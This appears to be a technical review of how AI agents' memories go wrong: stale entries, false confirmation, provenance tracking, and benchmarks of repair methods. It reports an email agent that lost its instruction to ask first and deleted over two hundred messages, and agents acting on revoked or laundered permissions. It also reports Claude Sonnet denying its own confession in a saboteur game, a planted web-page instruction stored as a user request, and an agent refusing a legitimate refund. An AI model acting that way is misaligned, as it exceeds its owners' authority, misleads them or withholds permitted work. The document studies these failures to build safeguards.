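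The patient is often a good independent source, as the man with the chest pain was. In *Patient and caregiver perceptions of electronic health records interoperability in the NHS*, a British focus group study, participants said they were the final authority on whether their records were accurate. Some were uncomfortable with this role because they lacked medical knowledge or couldn't remember the details. A patient's memory also isn't always independent of the record. If a doctor once read him a wrong diagnosis from the chart, he may repeat it to the next doctor in good faith.

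### A second agent with the same memory

If two agents read the same memory file and agree that the tests passed, their agreement shows only that the file contains that claim. Using two different models doesn't make their agreement evidence that the tests passed, although it may reduce mistakes in reading the file.

The same problem can arise when both agents do some checking. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them. They treated their agreement as a second safeguard, but both had relied on the same sign of identity. An attacker could have compromised that sign, and then both checks would have failed.

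A second agent helps more if it can observe something for itself. In August 2025, o3 shared a link to a Google form that it could open. The other agents couldn't open the link on their own computers, which showed that o3's success didn't mean the public could use the form. The agents lost two days before a human found the right link, but the other agents' reports did contain new information.

Separate tests can also share a flaw. During the poverty project, several agents spent a day verifying a web page that was still broken. One of them realised that o3's automatic test might have checked only whether the server responded, not what the page contained. If so, the test would have passed whether or not the page was correct, and repeating it, even with a different agent, would have added no evidence that the page was correct.

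### Logs of a search

A log showing that an agent spent four days looking for a file doesn't prove that the file exists, since a false entry may be the only reason the agent started looking. If anything, a failed search should lower the agent's confidence that the file exists. Suppose a search would find an existing file 80% of the time. Failure is then five times as likely if the file doesn't exist (100%) as if it does (20%), so one failed search changes the odds from 3 to 1 in favour of existence to 5 to 3 against.

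A later search led to the opposite mistake. In August 2025, the agents couldn't find a spreadsheet called the Environment Matrix and asked the organisers for help. The organisers couldn't find it either, remembered the 93 contacts and concluded that the agents had made this up too. *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* reports that the spreadsheet did exist, but o3 had forgotten to name the file.

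A search by name would have missed it every time, so ten failed searches of that kind were little better as evidence than one. The organisers had good reason to be suspicious, but they treated a failed search as stronger evidence than it was.

Kozobarich's account of agents that searched for an invented document and then accused humans of gaslighting closely resembles this episode. If it is the same one, the document was real. AI Digest's profile of o3 describes days of scrolling through old versions of a spreadsheet to find a document from 15 August, with "Environment Matrix" among the search terms. The agents' logs were still poor evidence that the document existed, because the agents had searched just as persistently for the contact list.

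For other questions, a log is the right source. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the group chat that it was one, then denied it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped chat log, which settled what Sonnet had written. Yet Sonnet's confident denial made other agents doubt the log, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

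### When use without trouble counts as evidence

A claim gains support when people or agents keep relying on it and nothing goes wrong, provided that a false claim would probably have caused trouble that somebody noticed. For example, a stored command for building a program gains support this way because a wrong command usually fails the first time an agent runs it.

Let d be the probability that one use exposes the claim if it is false, and suppose that a true claim never causes trouble. Each use without trouble then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/(1 − d). The table starts with odds of 3 to 1 from one observation and adds seven independent uses.

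| Chance that one use exposes a false claim | Odds after seven uses without trouble |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 to 1 |
| 5% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 50% | 384 to 1 |
| 67% (two thirds) | 6,561 to 1 |

Seven careful users who act on a claim can therefore provide as much evidence as seven new observations, but pasting the text without acting on it provides none. This evidence is also limited if some errors go unnoticed in use. If half of all false claims of a certain kind never cause noticeable trouble, the odds that such a claim is true can't rise above 6 to 1, however often agents rely on it.

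The "PE" entry stayed in the record for years without apparent trouble, perhaps because no doctor had needed to act on it before the chest pain. The Heifer claim met little resistance because the Claude models had made up most of the email addresses in their two campaigns, and only a few dozen of about 300 messages reached anyone. The people who read those messages had no easy way of knowing what Heifer had said, so their silence was very weak evidence that the claim was true.

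The contact list caused trouble as soon as the agents tried to use it. They assumed the file was lost, which let them keep believing that it existed. A test can expose a false claim only if the agent treats failure as a reason to doubt it.

Past success can also justify trusting a source more. If an agent's notes have been right 50 times, its next note deserves more trust than a stranger's. Doctors don't necessarily respond this way. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* found that residents who had first seen a series of correct suggestions were no more likely to accept wrong ones afterwards. Extra trust in an agent is reasonable only if it obtained the new information in the same way as before. Fifty accurate notes about files it opened are weak evidence that it can tell a polite rejection from an endorsement.

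## Stale entries and how to detect them

A stale entry was correct when written, but the fact it records has since changed, as in some of the copied intensive care notes.

Suppose a user moved from Paris to Lyon in June 2026. In December, her agent's memory might contain all of these entries.

| Entry | Written | Status in December |
|---|---|---|
| "The user lives in Paris" | March 2026 | Stale |
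| "The user lives in Marseille" | March 2026 | Wrong from the start |
| "The user is allergic to penicillin" | May 2024 | Old but still true |
| "The user lived in Paris until June 2026" | July 2026 | True, and useful as history |

Age alone doesn't show which of these entries are stale, since the allergy entry is almost two years older than the false statement about Paris. The agent also shouldn't delete everything about Paris, because it may need the old address to find a bill from the spring.

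A dated entry can't go stale. "In March 2026, the user lived in Paris" will always be true, whereas "the user lives in Paris" stopped being true after three months. But a later reader of the dated entry still has to decide whether the user lives in Paris now.

### Explicit replacement and implied invalidation

When a user says "I moved to Lyon", the agent gets a new value for a fact it already holds, so a program can handle the update by keeping only the latest value. In *TEPA*'s (2026) test of clean, explicit updates, 89.0% of answers were correct with a store that did this, compared with 58.3% with a store that only added entries. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) generated similar updates and found that frontier models answered every question correctly when they could read the whole history.

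Other changes are only implied. If the user mentions a new job in another town, her old commute is probably over, although she never mentioned the commute. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict. A new observation, combined with ordinary knowledge of the world, rules out an earlier belief, but nobody in the conversation says that the belief is out of date. The paper distinguishes two types of implicit conflict.

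- **Type I:** Both statements concern the same fact. A user who lived in Seattle talks about setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland.
- **Type II:** A change in one fact undermines another. A user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg.

The broken leg rules out cycling for only a few months. An agent that deleted the entry about cycling would have to learn about the habit again once the leg had healed, so it would do better to mark the entry as suspended.

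### The STALE test

Chao and colleagues used language models to write 400 such conflicts, half of each type, and had human experts review and edit them. They turned each pair of statements into two short conversations and placed these among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. They then asked three questions about each conflict. For the cyclist, these would be:

- **Direct question:** Does the user still cycle to work?
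- **False premise:** Can you write a maintenance plan, since the user rides a bike every day?
- **Advice:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table averages the two types of conflict. The score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the team's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
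| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.8% | 9.5% | 39.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem, a memory system | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |

LightMem did best of the five published memory systems, and the other four did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini on its own. Almost every system found Type II conflicts harder than Type I, with Gemini 3.1 Pro averaging 46% and 64% respectively.

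These scores are not an upper bound on what models can do, because the models date from early 2026 or before and results depend heavily on the set-up. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recast Type II conflicts as an agent returning to its team after an absence, and Gemini 3 Flash then scored 70% with one of the paper's simple baseline policies.

The false-premise scores may also be too harsh. The premise that the user rides every day comes from the question, which is the most recent statement the model has seen. A model could reasonably infer that the leg has healed, though a good answer would at least mention the injury.

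Some of the conflicts are debatable too. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The test treats this as proof that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on holiday. An agent should ask the user before changing the delivery address on this evidence.

A bigger gap in the design is that every scenario contains an outdated belief, so a system would lose no marks for doubting entries that were still true.

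### Retrieving the new fact without using it

Chao and colleagues looked inside LightMem to find where it failed. For the advice questions, its search returned the new evidence 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of the answers in those cases were still wrong.

Part of the problem arose when LightMem stored the new evidence. In 60.5% of cases, the outdated entry was among the three existing entries it checked, but it flagged only 3.3% of those as needing an update. The old and new entries then both remained in memory. LightMem ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so a stronger one might have detected more outdated entries.

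Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, found a similar gap in agents that use tools. In a typical task, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session and change the amount in another. The agent has to issue the refund in a later session, when only its memory contains the right amount. When an agent running GPT-4.1-mini searched its memory by similarity, the retrieved text contained the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

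The true figure is probably somewhat higher than 30, because the counting program searched the agent's commands for the exact value. A human check of 100 episodes found seven in which the agent had used the value in another format. Agents also failed to use facts when nothing had changed. On some tasks that needed several facts at once, they ignored up to half of the facts available to them in a full transcript.

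Memories that overwrite old values did better than similarity search. On customer support tasks where a fact had changed, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75% of the time with similarity search. It succeeded every time when it either overwrote old facts in a store or rewrote a summary after each session.

Mishra and Mishra then corrupted 30% of the records with stale values. The success rate fell by 25 percentage points with a hybrid memory, which combined the fact store with similarity search, and by 20 points with the fact store alone. Only the hybrid's loss remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the two losses are too close to show that the hybrid is more fragile.

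Much of this confusion comes from agents seeing both values without dates. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Two of the memories always returned the same current statement first, but one also returned older versions below it, while the other had overwritten them.

| What the reading model saw | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 |
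|---|---|---|
| Current version only, no dates | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Current and old versions, no dates | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Current and old versions, with years | 98.3% | 95.7% |

Printing the year next to each statement therefore solved nearly the whole problem with almost no extra work. This works when the dates are right and the newest statement is the current one, which was always true in this data. It would do little for the cyclist with the broken leg, because there is no newer statement about cycling.

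An agent may also lose the update before anyone asks about it. Patel asked models 78 questions about facts that had changed during a conversation. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when given the full text, but only 77% when it had to rely on notes of up to 300 characters that it rewrote after each session.

These notes are only two or three sentences long, so Patel also tried longer ones. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two sessions to 48, and notes 24 times as long didn't help. However, the test had only 25 questions, which may be too few to detect a modest improvement.

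Many of the failures seem to be ordinary forgetting. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about Rachel. Every question was about a changed fact, so the test can't show whether changed facts are harder to retain than others. In a single run, training on invented examples raised a small model's score from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78.

### Revising old entries at writing time

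Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that looks for outdated entries as soon as new evidence arrives. It works as follows:

1. A model extracts possible changes from the new session, such as an injury.
2. The system gathers the old entries that the change might affect. It looks under the same topic, under related topics (an injury may affect commuting) and among the most similar entries elsewhere.
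3. A model decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown.
4. When a question comes in, the answering model may rely only on active entries. If the question presupposes a stale one, the system rejects the premise.

With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall STALE score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It scored 76.5% on false premises, which accounted for almost all of its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored only 37.5% on advice, so a clean memory didn't ensure that the model used it.

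CUPMem depends on a fixed list of topics, which suits facts about a person's daily life better than, say, a software project. It is also expensive. Chao and colleagues spent about 37 cents per scenario on it, compared with 2 cents for LightMem. Xiong and colleagues found that it used about two million tokens per scenario, four times as many as their own system, which checks old entries only when an agent returns to work. CUPMem was more accurate, though, scoring 81% against 59% on a set of Type II conflicts.

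Marking an entry stale is safer than deleting it. Murshed tested a method in which a model, Qwen2.5-14B in this case, keeps, rewrites or deletes the five stored facts most similar to each new one. The model also deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention. The search later returned neither the old nor the new version of 13% of the facts.

### Five systems and a revoked rule

Marking an entry as stale is useful only if something acts on the mark. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, stored a revoked rule and its replacement in five memory systems, then had an agent decide based on what each system returned. In one scenario, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new rule forbade this.

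When the researchers described the change in plain text, the systems often failed to record it. Graphiti marked the old rule as revoked in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six. Cognee, langmem and mem0 never did, and stored both rules as current. Zep also didn't pass the mark on to the application, so the application couldn't filter out revoked rules.

The researchers also marked the old rule themselves where a system allowed it. Cognee and langmem then deleted the rule, and mem0 withheld it by default. Graphiti, and mem0 with its filter switched off, returned the old rule every time and ranked it above its replacement. In these two set-ups, nine models took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. A filter that removed marked rules reduced this to zero.

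The agents saw the text of both rules but not the mark showing which was outdated, so a more capable model had little extra information to use. GPT-5.5 still chose the unsafe action a third of the time. Telling the models to ignore outdated rules only reduced the overall rate of unsafe choices to 37.2%, because they still could not tell which rules those were.

### Permissions that nobody granted

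These errors are dangerous when they affect stored permissions, because the agent acts on what it believes it is allowed to do. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, describe an email agent that was supposed to ask its owner before acting. In February 2026, it lost this instruction when it compacted its context, then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

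The EAL-Bench test uses two models. A writer reads an organisation's messages in order and maintains a memory of who may do what. An executor receives only this memory and a request, and either acts or refuses. A hidden ledger determines which requests are authorised. None of the scenarios includes an attacker.

In one example, a buyer may order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000. An amendment then limits the permission to lunches. Later, a record in the purchasing software lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". This record describes the supplier and doesn't change the buyer's permission, but the writer adds refreshments to the permission anyway, and the executor places a $6,000 order for them.

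When the writer updated structured records step by step, memory made 45.4% of unauthorised requests look authorised in finance, the worst of three fields. When memory contained a false permission, the executors acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers replaced it with a correct memory, the executors did so in one of 390 trials.

The false permissions had two main causes. Some were stale because the writer tried to record a revocation but the update failed a format check, so the old permission stayed in force. Others were wrong from the start because the writer mistook a restatement for a new grant. In one experiment, false permissions appeared for 0.5% of requests when nobody restated a revoked permission, 17.5% after two restatements, and 13.4% after four.

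The agent's own logs can have the same effect as a restatement. When Cerruti and colleagues fed logs of the executor's decisions back to the writers, the writers created 171 permissions that cited only the logs. A control with neutral messages produced four. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points. The larger effect was that the agents refused legitimate requests more often.

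Strict safeguards had a similar drawback. One filter discarded any permission that cited a source without the authority to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. The cases are synthetic, so these rates may not carry over to real companies.

### Expiry dates

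The simplest way to catch stale entries is to give each one an expiry date, after which the agent has to check it. The date should depend on how quickly that type of fact changes.

Suppose an agent stores two entries on the same day: "The latest release of our app is 4.2" and "The customer lives in Lyon." Assume a new release has a 10% chance of coming out each day, and the customer moves once every five years on average, a daily probability of 1 in 1,825. If h is the daily probability of a change, an entry is still correct after t days with probability (1 − h)^t.

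| Age of entry | Release number still correct | Address still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90% | 99.9% |
| 7 days | 48% | 99.6% |
| 30 days | 4% | 98% |
| 1 year | almost 0% | 82% |

A single 30-day limit would suit neither entry. The release number would be more likely wrong than right from the seventh day on, and the agent would keep using it for another three weeks. The address would still be correct 98% of the time when it expired, so almost every alarm would be false. To keep each entry at least 90% likely to be correct, the release number should expire after one day and the address after 192 days.

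Expiry dates miss any change that happens before the deadline. The customer may move the day after giving her address. Resetting the expiry date whenever the agent rewords an entry would make this worse. If an entry expires while it is still true, the only result is an unnecessary check, unless the program deletes expired entries. In that case, it will eventually delete a true entry that matters, such as a record of an allergy.

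Murshed's study offers the closest evidence, although it applied the same rule to all facts. Scoring newer entries higher raised the share of searches that ranked the current version first from 46% to 78%. Taking the two most similar entries and putting the newer one first achieved 93%. This second rule mostly compares versions of the same fact, so it is less likely to push down an old entry that is still true.

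### Contradiction checks

A contradiction check looks for memory entries that can't both be true and withholds the older one. It could catch a customer's old address if she later mentions her new flat in Geneva. But if memory lists 4.2 as the current release and nobody tells the agent that 4.3 is out, the check will miss the error because no entry contradicts 4.2.

Shen and colleagues put such a check between the agent and its memory. When the memory systems had to infer a change from plain text, the check caught 8 of the 18 revoked records they returned, but it also withheld 22 of 132 current ones. Withholding a current record can be worse than having no check, because that record may contain the rule that forbids an action. With cognee, unsafe actions rose slightly, from 44 out of 810 without the check to 53 with it.

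An early version of the check treated the first search result as the newest. On a system that provided no dates, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The later version keeps both entries and reports the conflict if it can't determine which is older.

Removing stale answers doesn't always produce more correct ones. *TASK Memory* (2026) tested automatic links from old entries to their replacements. In one set-up with Llama-3.1-8B, the links cut stale answers about revised facts from 13% to zero, but correct answers also fell, from 70% to 59%. With Qwen3-8B, the same method raised correct answers from 33% to 79%.

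Xiong and colleagues' system also looks for implied conflicts. When an agent returns to a team, one step lists recent events that might undermine its old entries, and a second step checks each event against the entry it might undermine. On a test that mixed valid and outdated information, the agent kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected at least 98% of the outdated information. On a test where new information explicitly replaced old, the extra steps did not consistently improve results.

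### Chronology checks

When two statements conflict, a model should usually trust the newer one, but it may get the order wrong or misquote its evidence. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) introduces StateAuditor to guard against these errors. It examines a draft answer before the assistant sends it.

1. A model proposes a change in the user's life, such as a move from Seattle to Austin, and quotes one statement for each city.
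2. Ordinary code matches each quotation to a single entry in memory, takes the dates from those entries and checks that the Austin statement is newer.
3. If the change passes, a model rewrites the draft to fit it.

The search starts from changes in memory because a draft may depend on a stale fact without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas can be full of places in Seattle without mentioning that the user lives there. When GPT-5.5 looked only for outdated claims in the draft, it found 88% of them in answers to direct questions but 38% in answers to requests for advice.

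StateAuditor scored 73.6% on the STALE questions, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version that didn't propose changes in this way. The date check didn't measurably improve accuracy. On a sample of 100 scenarios, accuracy was 73.3% with the check and 74.0% without it. The check made little difference because the model rarely proposed a change with bad evidence, and it would matter more with a weaker model.

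The check's main weakness is that a newer statement doesn't always replace an older one. "I'm in Geneva this week" is newer than "I live in Lyon", but both can be true. Sun and He gave the check 290 pairs with genuine quotations in the right order, in which the second statement didn't supersede the first. The check wrongly accepted all 290. In EAL-Bench, a restatement of an old permission may be newer than the revocation, so a rule that always follows the latest message would restore the permission.

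StateAuditor's false alarms were mostly questions to the user. In 237 cases without a conflict, it wrongly corrected only seven answers. But it rewrote about 80% of these answers, usually to ask the user to confirm something, and the judges considered most of the questions unnecessary. A version that only made corrections rewrote 3% of these answers and scored 72.3%. The full version cost about 34 cents per scenario and delayed each answer by about five seconds.

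### Looking at the source again

An agent can also check the source just before it acts, for example by looking up the current release with a single command. This catches changes that left no trace in memory. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) changed the strength of one drug in the records of 13 patients. Two small models listed the new strength every time when they reread the records, compared with eight or nine times when they used updated memory.

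Rebuilding memory from the full history can reduce errors, but the rebuild has to come late. In EAL-Bench, writers that rebuilt their memory this way after every three blocks of messages allowed 4.3% of unauthorised actions on average, instead of 27.7%, and blocked no more legitimate ones. In a smaller test on purchasing, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading message, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

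Rereading fails if the source is out of date, or if the agent picks the wrong one, as with the purchasing record that listed refreshments. Some facts have no source except a person. To check the address, the agent has to ask the customer, who will lose patience if it asks every week.

Too much checking can also stop legitimate work. In the refund tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time even with a full transcript. It often quoted the right amount but refused to pay it without a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages. Mishra and Mishra count this as a failure, though a real company might prefer an agent that hesitates when a customer has persuaded it to raise the refund over several sessions.

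Whether a check is worth it depends on the stakes as well as the age of the entry. Let p be the probability that the entry is stale, L the loss from acting on it if it is, and c the cost of checking. The agent should check if

p × L > c.

Say a wrong release number wastes $5 of somebody's time and looking up the current one costs one cent. After one day, p is 10% and the expected loss is 50 cents, so the agent should look it up every time. It might as well store where to find the number instead of the number itself.

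For the address, suppose a lost parcel costs $20 and bothering the customer costs the equivalent of $1. After 30 days, p is 1.6% and the expected loss is 33 cents, so the agent should send the parcel without asking. After a year, the expected loss is about $3.60, so it should ask. If the parcel contains a $2,000 laptop, the agent should ask even after 30 days, because the expected loss is about $33.

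## Tracing entries to their sources and repairing them

An agent can check an entry against its source only if the entry has provenance, a recorded link to its source and date. If the source has changed, the agent also needs provenance to find every other entry that relied on it.

### What a provenance record contains

Suppose an assistant reads a patient's pharmacy record, extracts a fact from it and later uses the fact in a summary. The table, adapted from an example in Chu, shows a provenance record for these steps.

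| | Pharmacy record | Extracted fact | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "Metoprolol 50 mg, twice daily" | "Takes metoprolol" | "Has a heart condition, on treatment" |
| Source | Pharmacy system | Pharmacy record, version 1 | Extracted fact |
| Date | 3 November | 3 November | 5 November |
| Author | Pharmacist | Assistant | Assistant |
| Observed or inferred | Observed | Inferred | Inferred |
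| Entries that depend on it | Extracted fact | Summary | None yet |

A week later, the pharmacy withdraws the record because it belongs to another patient. The bottom row links the record to the extracted fact, and that fact to the summary, so the assistant can correct both. A search for "metoprolol" would have missed the summary, which doesn't name the drug.

The source row lets a doctor who doubts the summary trace it back to the pharmacy record and see which version the assistant read. Rewording an entry shouldn't change its date.

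### Marking copied text in hospitals

ECRI Institute's *Safe Practice Recommendations for Copy and Paste* (2017) recommends making similar information available for copied text. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, developed the advice with clinicians and software companies and first released it in 2016. Two of its four recommendations are that software should make copied text easy to identify and that readers should be able to find its source, context, author, time and date. The other two concern staff training and monitoring.

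Clinicians often copy notes without checking them. Tsou and colleagues cite a survey of 143 dermatology residents in which 83% said they had copied an earlier author's account of a patient's history without confirming it. Clinicians whom Corby and colleagues interviewed also described people copying from others' notes without naming the source.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supported both recommendations after studying how clinicians used the American military's record system. Lowry, Ramaiah and colleagues (2017) add in *Examining the Copy and Paste Function in the Use of Electronic Health Records* that readers need to know who copied the text and what that person changed. Miliard's *NIST weighs in on EHR copy-and-paste safety* quotes the report's demand that software display a "chain of custody" for copied text. The software should display this only when a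 reader asks, because constant display could overwhelm clinicians and lead to mistakes. NIST also wanted a way to confirm that the author had read and edited the copied text, though a busy doctor could click a confirmation button without reading anything.

Several organisations told ECRI's working group that marking copied text had slowed their systems considerably, and Tsou and colleagues warn that users may turn the feature off. But marking is technically possible. Healthcare Innovation's *Clinicians Copy and Paste About Half of Text in EHR Progress Notes* describes a study of 23,630 notes at a San Francisco hospital whose software records the origin of each character. In a typical note, clinicians had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36%. Highlighting the copied text would mark almost half of such a note, which does little to help the reader find the few statements that are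 wrong.

Highlighting what is new might work better. The review *Seeing Your Stories* describes a tool that did this and reports that the tool helped clinicians find and combine information.

There is little evidence on whether readers catch more errors when they can see where text came from. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested on-demand source checking with AI summaries of invented patient charts. When a clinician clicked a sentence in the summary, the software opened the original note and highlighted the matching sentence. The 46 participants gave the software an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and several said it saved them from scrolling through whole notes. However, participants chose what to check, and the study measured their opinions rather than how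 many errors they found.

The software in that study also chose its links by similarity of meaning. It labelled a summary sentence "verified" if the best match in the note scored at least 0.70. But similar sentences can contradict each other. "Severe narrowing of the valve" would probably score high against "moderate narrowing of the valve", so the software could label as "verified" an error that a doctor needs to catch.

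The pilot study *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025) measured performance more directly. Physicians who relied on AI summaries with links to the source documents often reviewed charts more efficiently and were no less accurate. However, the summaries may have saved time even without the links.

### How PACMI spreads an update

Showing readers the source leaves the work of repair to them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use provenance to find and mark outdated entries automatically. Their system stores memory as a graph, in which each entry is a point and each link runs from one entry to another. There are four types of link in the method:

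- **Supports:** one entry is a reason to believe another.
- **Used by:** a decision or a later entry relied on this one.
- **Updates:** new evidence replaces an old entry.
- **Contradicts:** new evidence conflicts with an old entry.

Every entry also has one of four validity states. When the agent searches its memory to answer a question about the present, the state raises or lowers the entry's score.

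| State | Meaning | Change to search score |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Can support current decisions | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | Depends on something that has changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | Kept mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | −0.22 |

Wang and colleagues explain the method with a hotel booking. Suppose an agent's memory contains "Hotel X has a free room on 10 January". This supports "Hotel X is the best choice for this trip", which the agent used to decide to book there. The agent then learns that the hotel has sold out.

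1. PACMI adds the news to the graph and picks up to six old entries that it might affect.
2. A language model judges how the news relates to each of them, for example as an update, a contradiction or a duplicate. Fixed rules then correct some of these judgements.
3. The entry about the free room becomes superseded.
4. PACMI follows the links onward from that entry. The claim that Hotel X is the best choice now needs verification, and the decision to book becomes historical only. If several paths lead to the same entry, it gets whichever state is lowest in the table.
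5. When a question arrives, PACMI searches the memory with the adjusted scores. A model also checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact. If it does, PACMI adds the old and current facts to the prompt.

An entry about a similar hotel nearby stays active because no link connects it to the change. PACMI also keeps the original text of every entry, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

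Wang and colleagues compare this to truth maintenance systems, which date from 1979. These programs recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when those reasons no longer held. PACMI applies the idea to ordinary sentences and uses a language model to judge which of them new evidence replaces.

### PACMI's results

The test had 100 cases, each with six old entries, one new piece of evidence and three questions. One question asked about the present, one assumed an outdated fact and one asked about the past.

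| System | Present | Outdated assumption | Past | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| A system that links related notes but doesn't track validity | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| A model that rewrites old entries | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |

PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions, compared with 29 for the runner-up. The rewriting model did badly on questions about the past because it had overwritten the answers.

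Most of PACMI's lead came from checking the question for outdated assumptions. Without this step, PACMI wrongly answered 50 of the 100 questions that contained an outdated assumption, instead of 3. Following the links onward made less difference. When Wang and colleagues switched that off, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The memories were probably too small for the links to matter much. The answering model saw five of the seven items in each case, and these included the new evidence almost 99% of the time, so it could infer without the links that the old plan no longer held. Wang and colleagues didn't test a memory with thousands of entries, where a search might return the old booking without the news about the hotel, and the mark on the booking would then be the only warning.

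PACMI also needed 400 extra model calls, four times as many as the next-highest system. DeepSeek V4 Pro both answered the questions and graded the answers, so the scores may be too high.

The study's main limit is that the researchers supplied the links between old entries, so PACMI didn't have to build the graph. The chain also had the same shape in all 100 cases. PACMI marked every affected entry correctly, but Wang and colleagues say this only confirms that the program follows links as intended.

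A working agent would have to record the links itself, and would miss some. If it has a 90% chance of recording each link, it records all five links in a chain only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A repair that follows the links would leave everything beyond the first missing one active. The agent's program could instead link each new entry to everything in the context window at the time of writing. This would miss few links, but a change to one file might then make most of a day's notes suspect. Wang and colleagues list a test with missing and false links as the most important next experiment.

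### Entries with more than one source

PACMI's rule can also cast doubt on entries that are still well supported. Suppose two separate documents record a patient's penicillin allergy, and the hospital withdraws one of them because of a filing mistake. If the update spreads along every link, the allergy entry will need verification, even though the other document is enough to support it.

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, propose a more precise rule. An entry stays supported as long as at least one set of sources sufficient to establish it survives intact. If either document alone establishes the allergy, the entry stays supported if the other is lost. If a conclusion needs both documents, losing either removes its support.

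They also define when two entries count as independent evidence. Let R(u) and R(v) be the sets of accepted original sources behind entries u and v. The entries are independent only if neither set is empty and the sets have nothing in common:

R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅.

Eight notes copied from one examination trace to the same source, so they count as one observation. Counting them this way would prevent much of the false confirmation described earlier, but only if the graph records where each copy came from.

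He and Yu's design also classifies every entry as an observed event, a report attributed to somebody, something derived from other entries, or unverified material such as a model's guess or a retrieved web page. An entry that depends on unverified material can never become an observed event or a report. This blocks a mistake they describe, in which an agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction that the user wants certain data made public, summarises the page into the user's profile, and later tells her, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

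Before the agent sends a message, a checking program compares each statement about the agent or its user with the stored evidence. He and Yu tested this without a language model, on 24 cases they wrote by hand. The program blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe statements and passed all 5 legitimate ones. A simpler rule based only on source labels let 18 of the 19 unsafe statements through.

These results show that the program follows its own rules, and He and Yu claim no more than that. The test left out the hardest step, turning free text into claims that a program can compare with the record. Five legitimate statements are too few to show how often the checks would block true ones. That risk is real, because the strict source filter that Cerruti and colleagues tested stopped many legitimate actions.

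Some agents already use a simpler version. According to OpenClaw's *Provenance*, the agent program OpenClaw labels each piece of its memory as coming from the owner, the agent, the system or an untrusted source. It stores the label separately from the text, so nothing written in the text can raise its trust level. It also leaves out untrusted and system material when it consolidates memory in the background. But everything from the agent gets the same label, which doesn't distinguish what the agent saw from what it guessed.

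### Repairing memory or rereading the records

Even with perfect links, repairing memory may not be worthwhile. Chu compared it with rereading the current documents, using anonymised intensive care records from a public database. Each record had medication orders, a problem list and laboratory results. After the documents changed, a model had to list the patient's medication from the pharmacy records alone. In other tasks it had to list the patient's medical problems.

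Chu mainly compared four methods:

- **Rereading:** the model reads all current documents each time and keeps no memory.
- **Cache:** the model stores facts from each document and extracts them again only from a document that has changed.
- **Local repair:** the model stores facts and summaries, and rewrites only those that depend on the changed document.
- **Rebuilding:** the model rewrites the whole memory after every change.

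The program extracted facts from one document at a time, so each fact's source document was always known. This is a practical way to get some of the links that PACMI's test supplied in advance.

In one test, the hospital system withdrew a pharmacy record that belonged to another patient. The results are for 20 patients whose records Chu had held out until then. A list counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right drugs.

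| Method | Correct lists, Qwen | Tokens per patient, Qwen | Correct lists, Mistral | Tokens per patient, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 18 | 1,827 | 14 | 2,018 |
| Cache | 15 | 4,129 | 13 | 4,924 |
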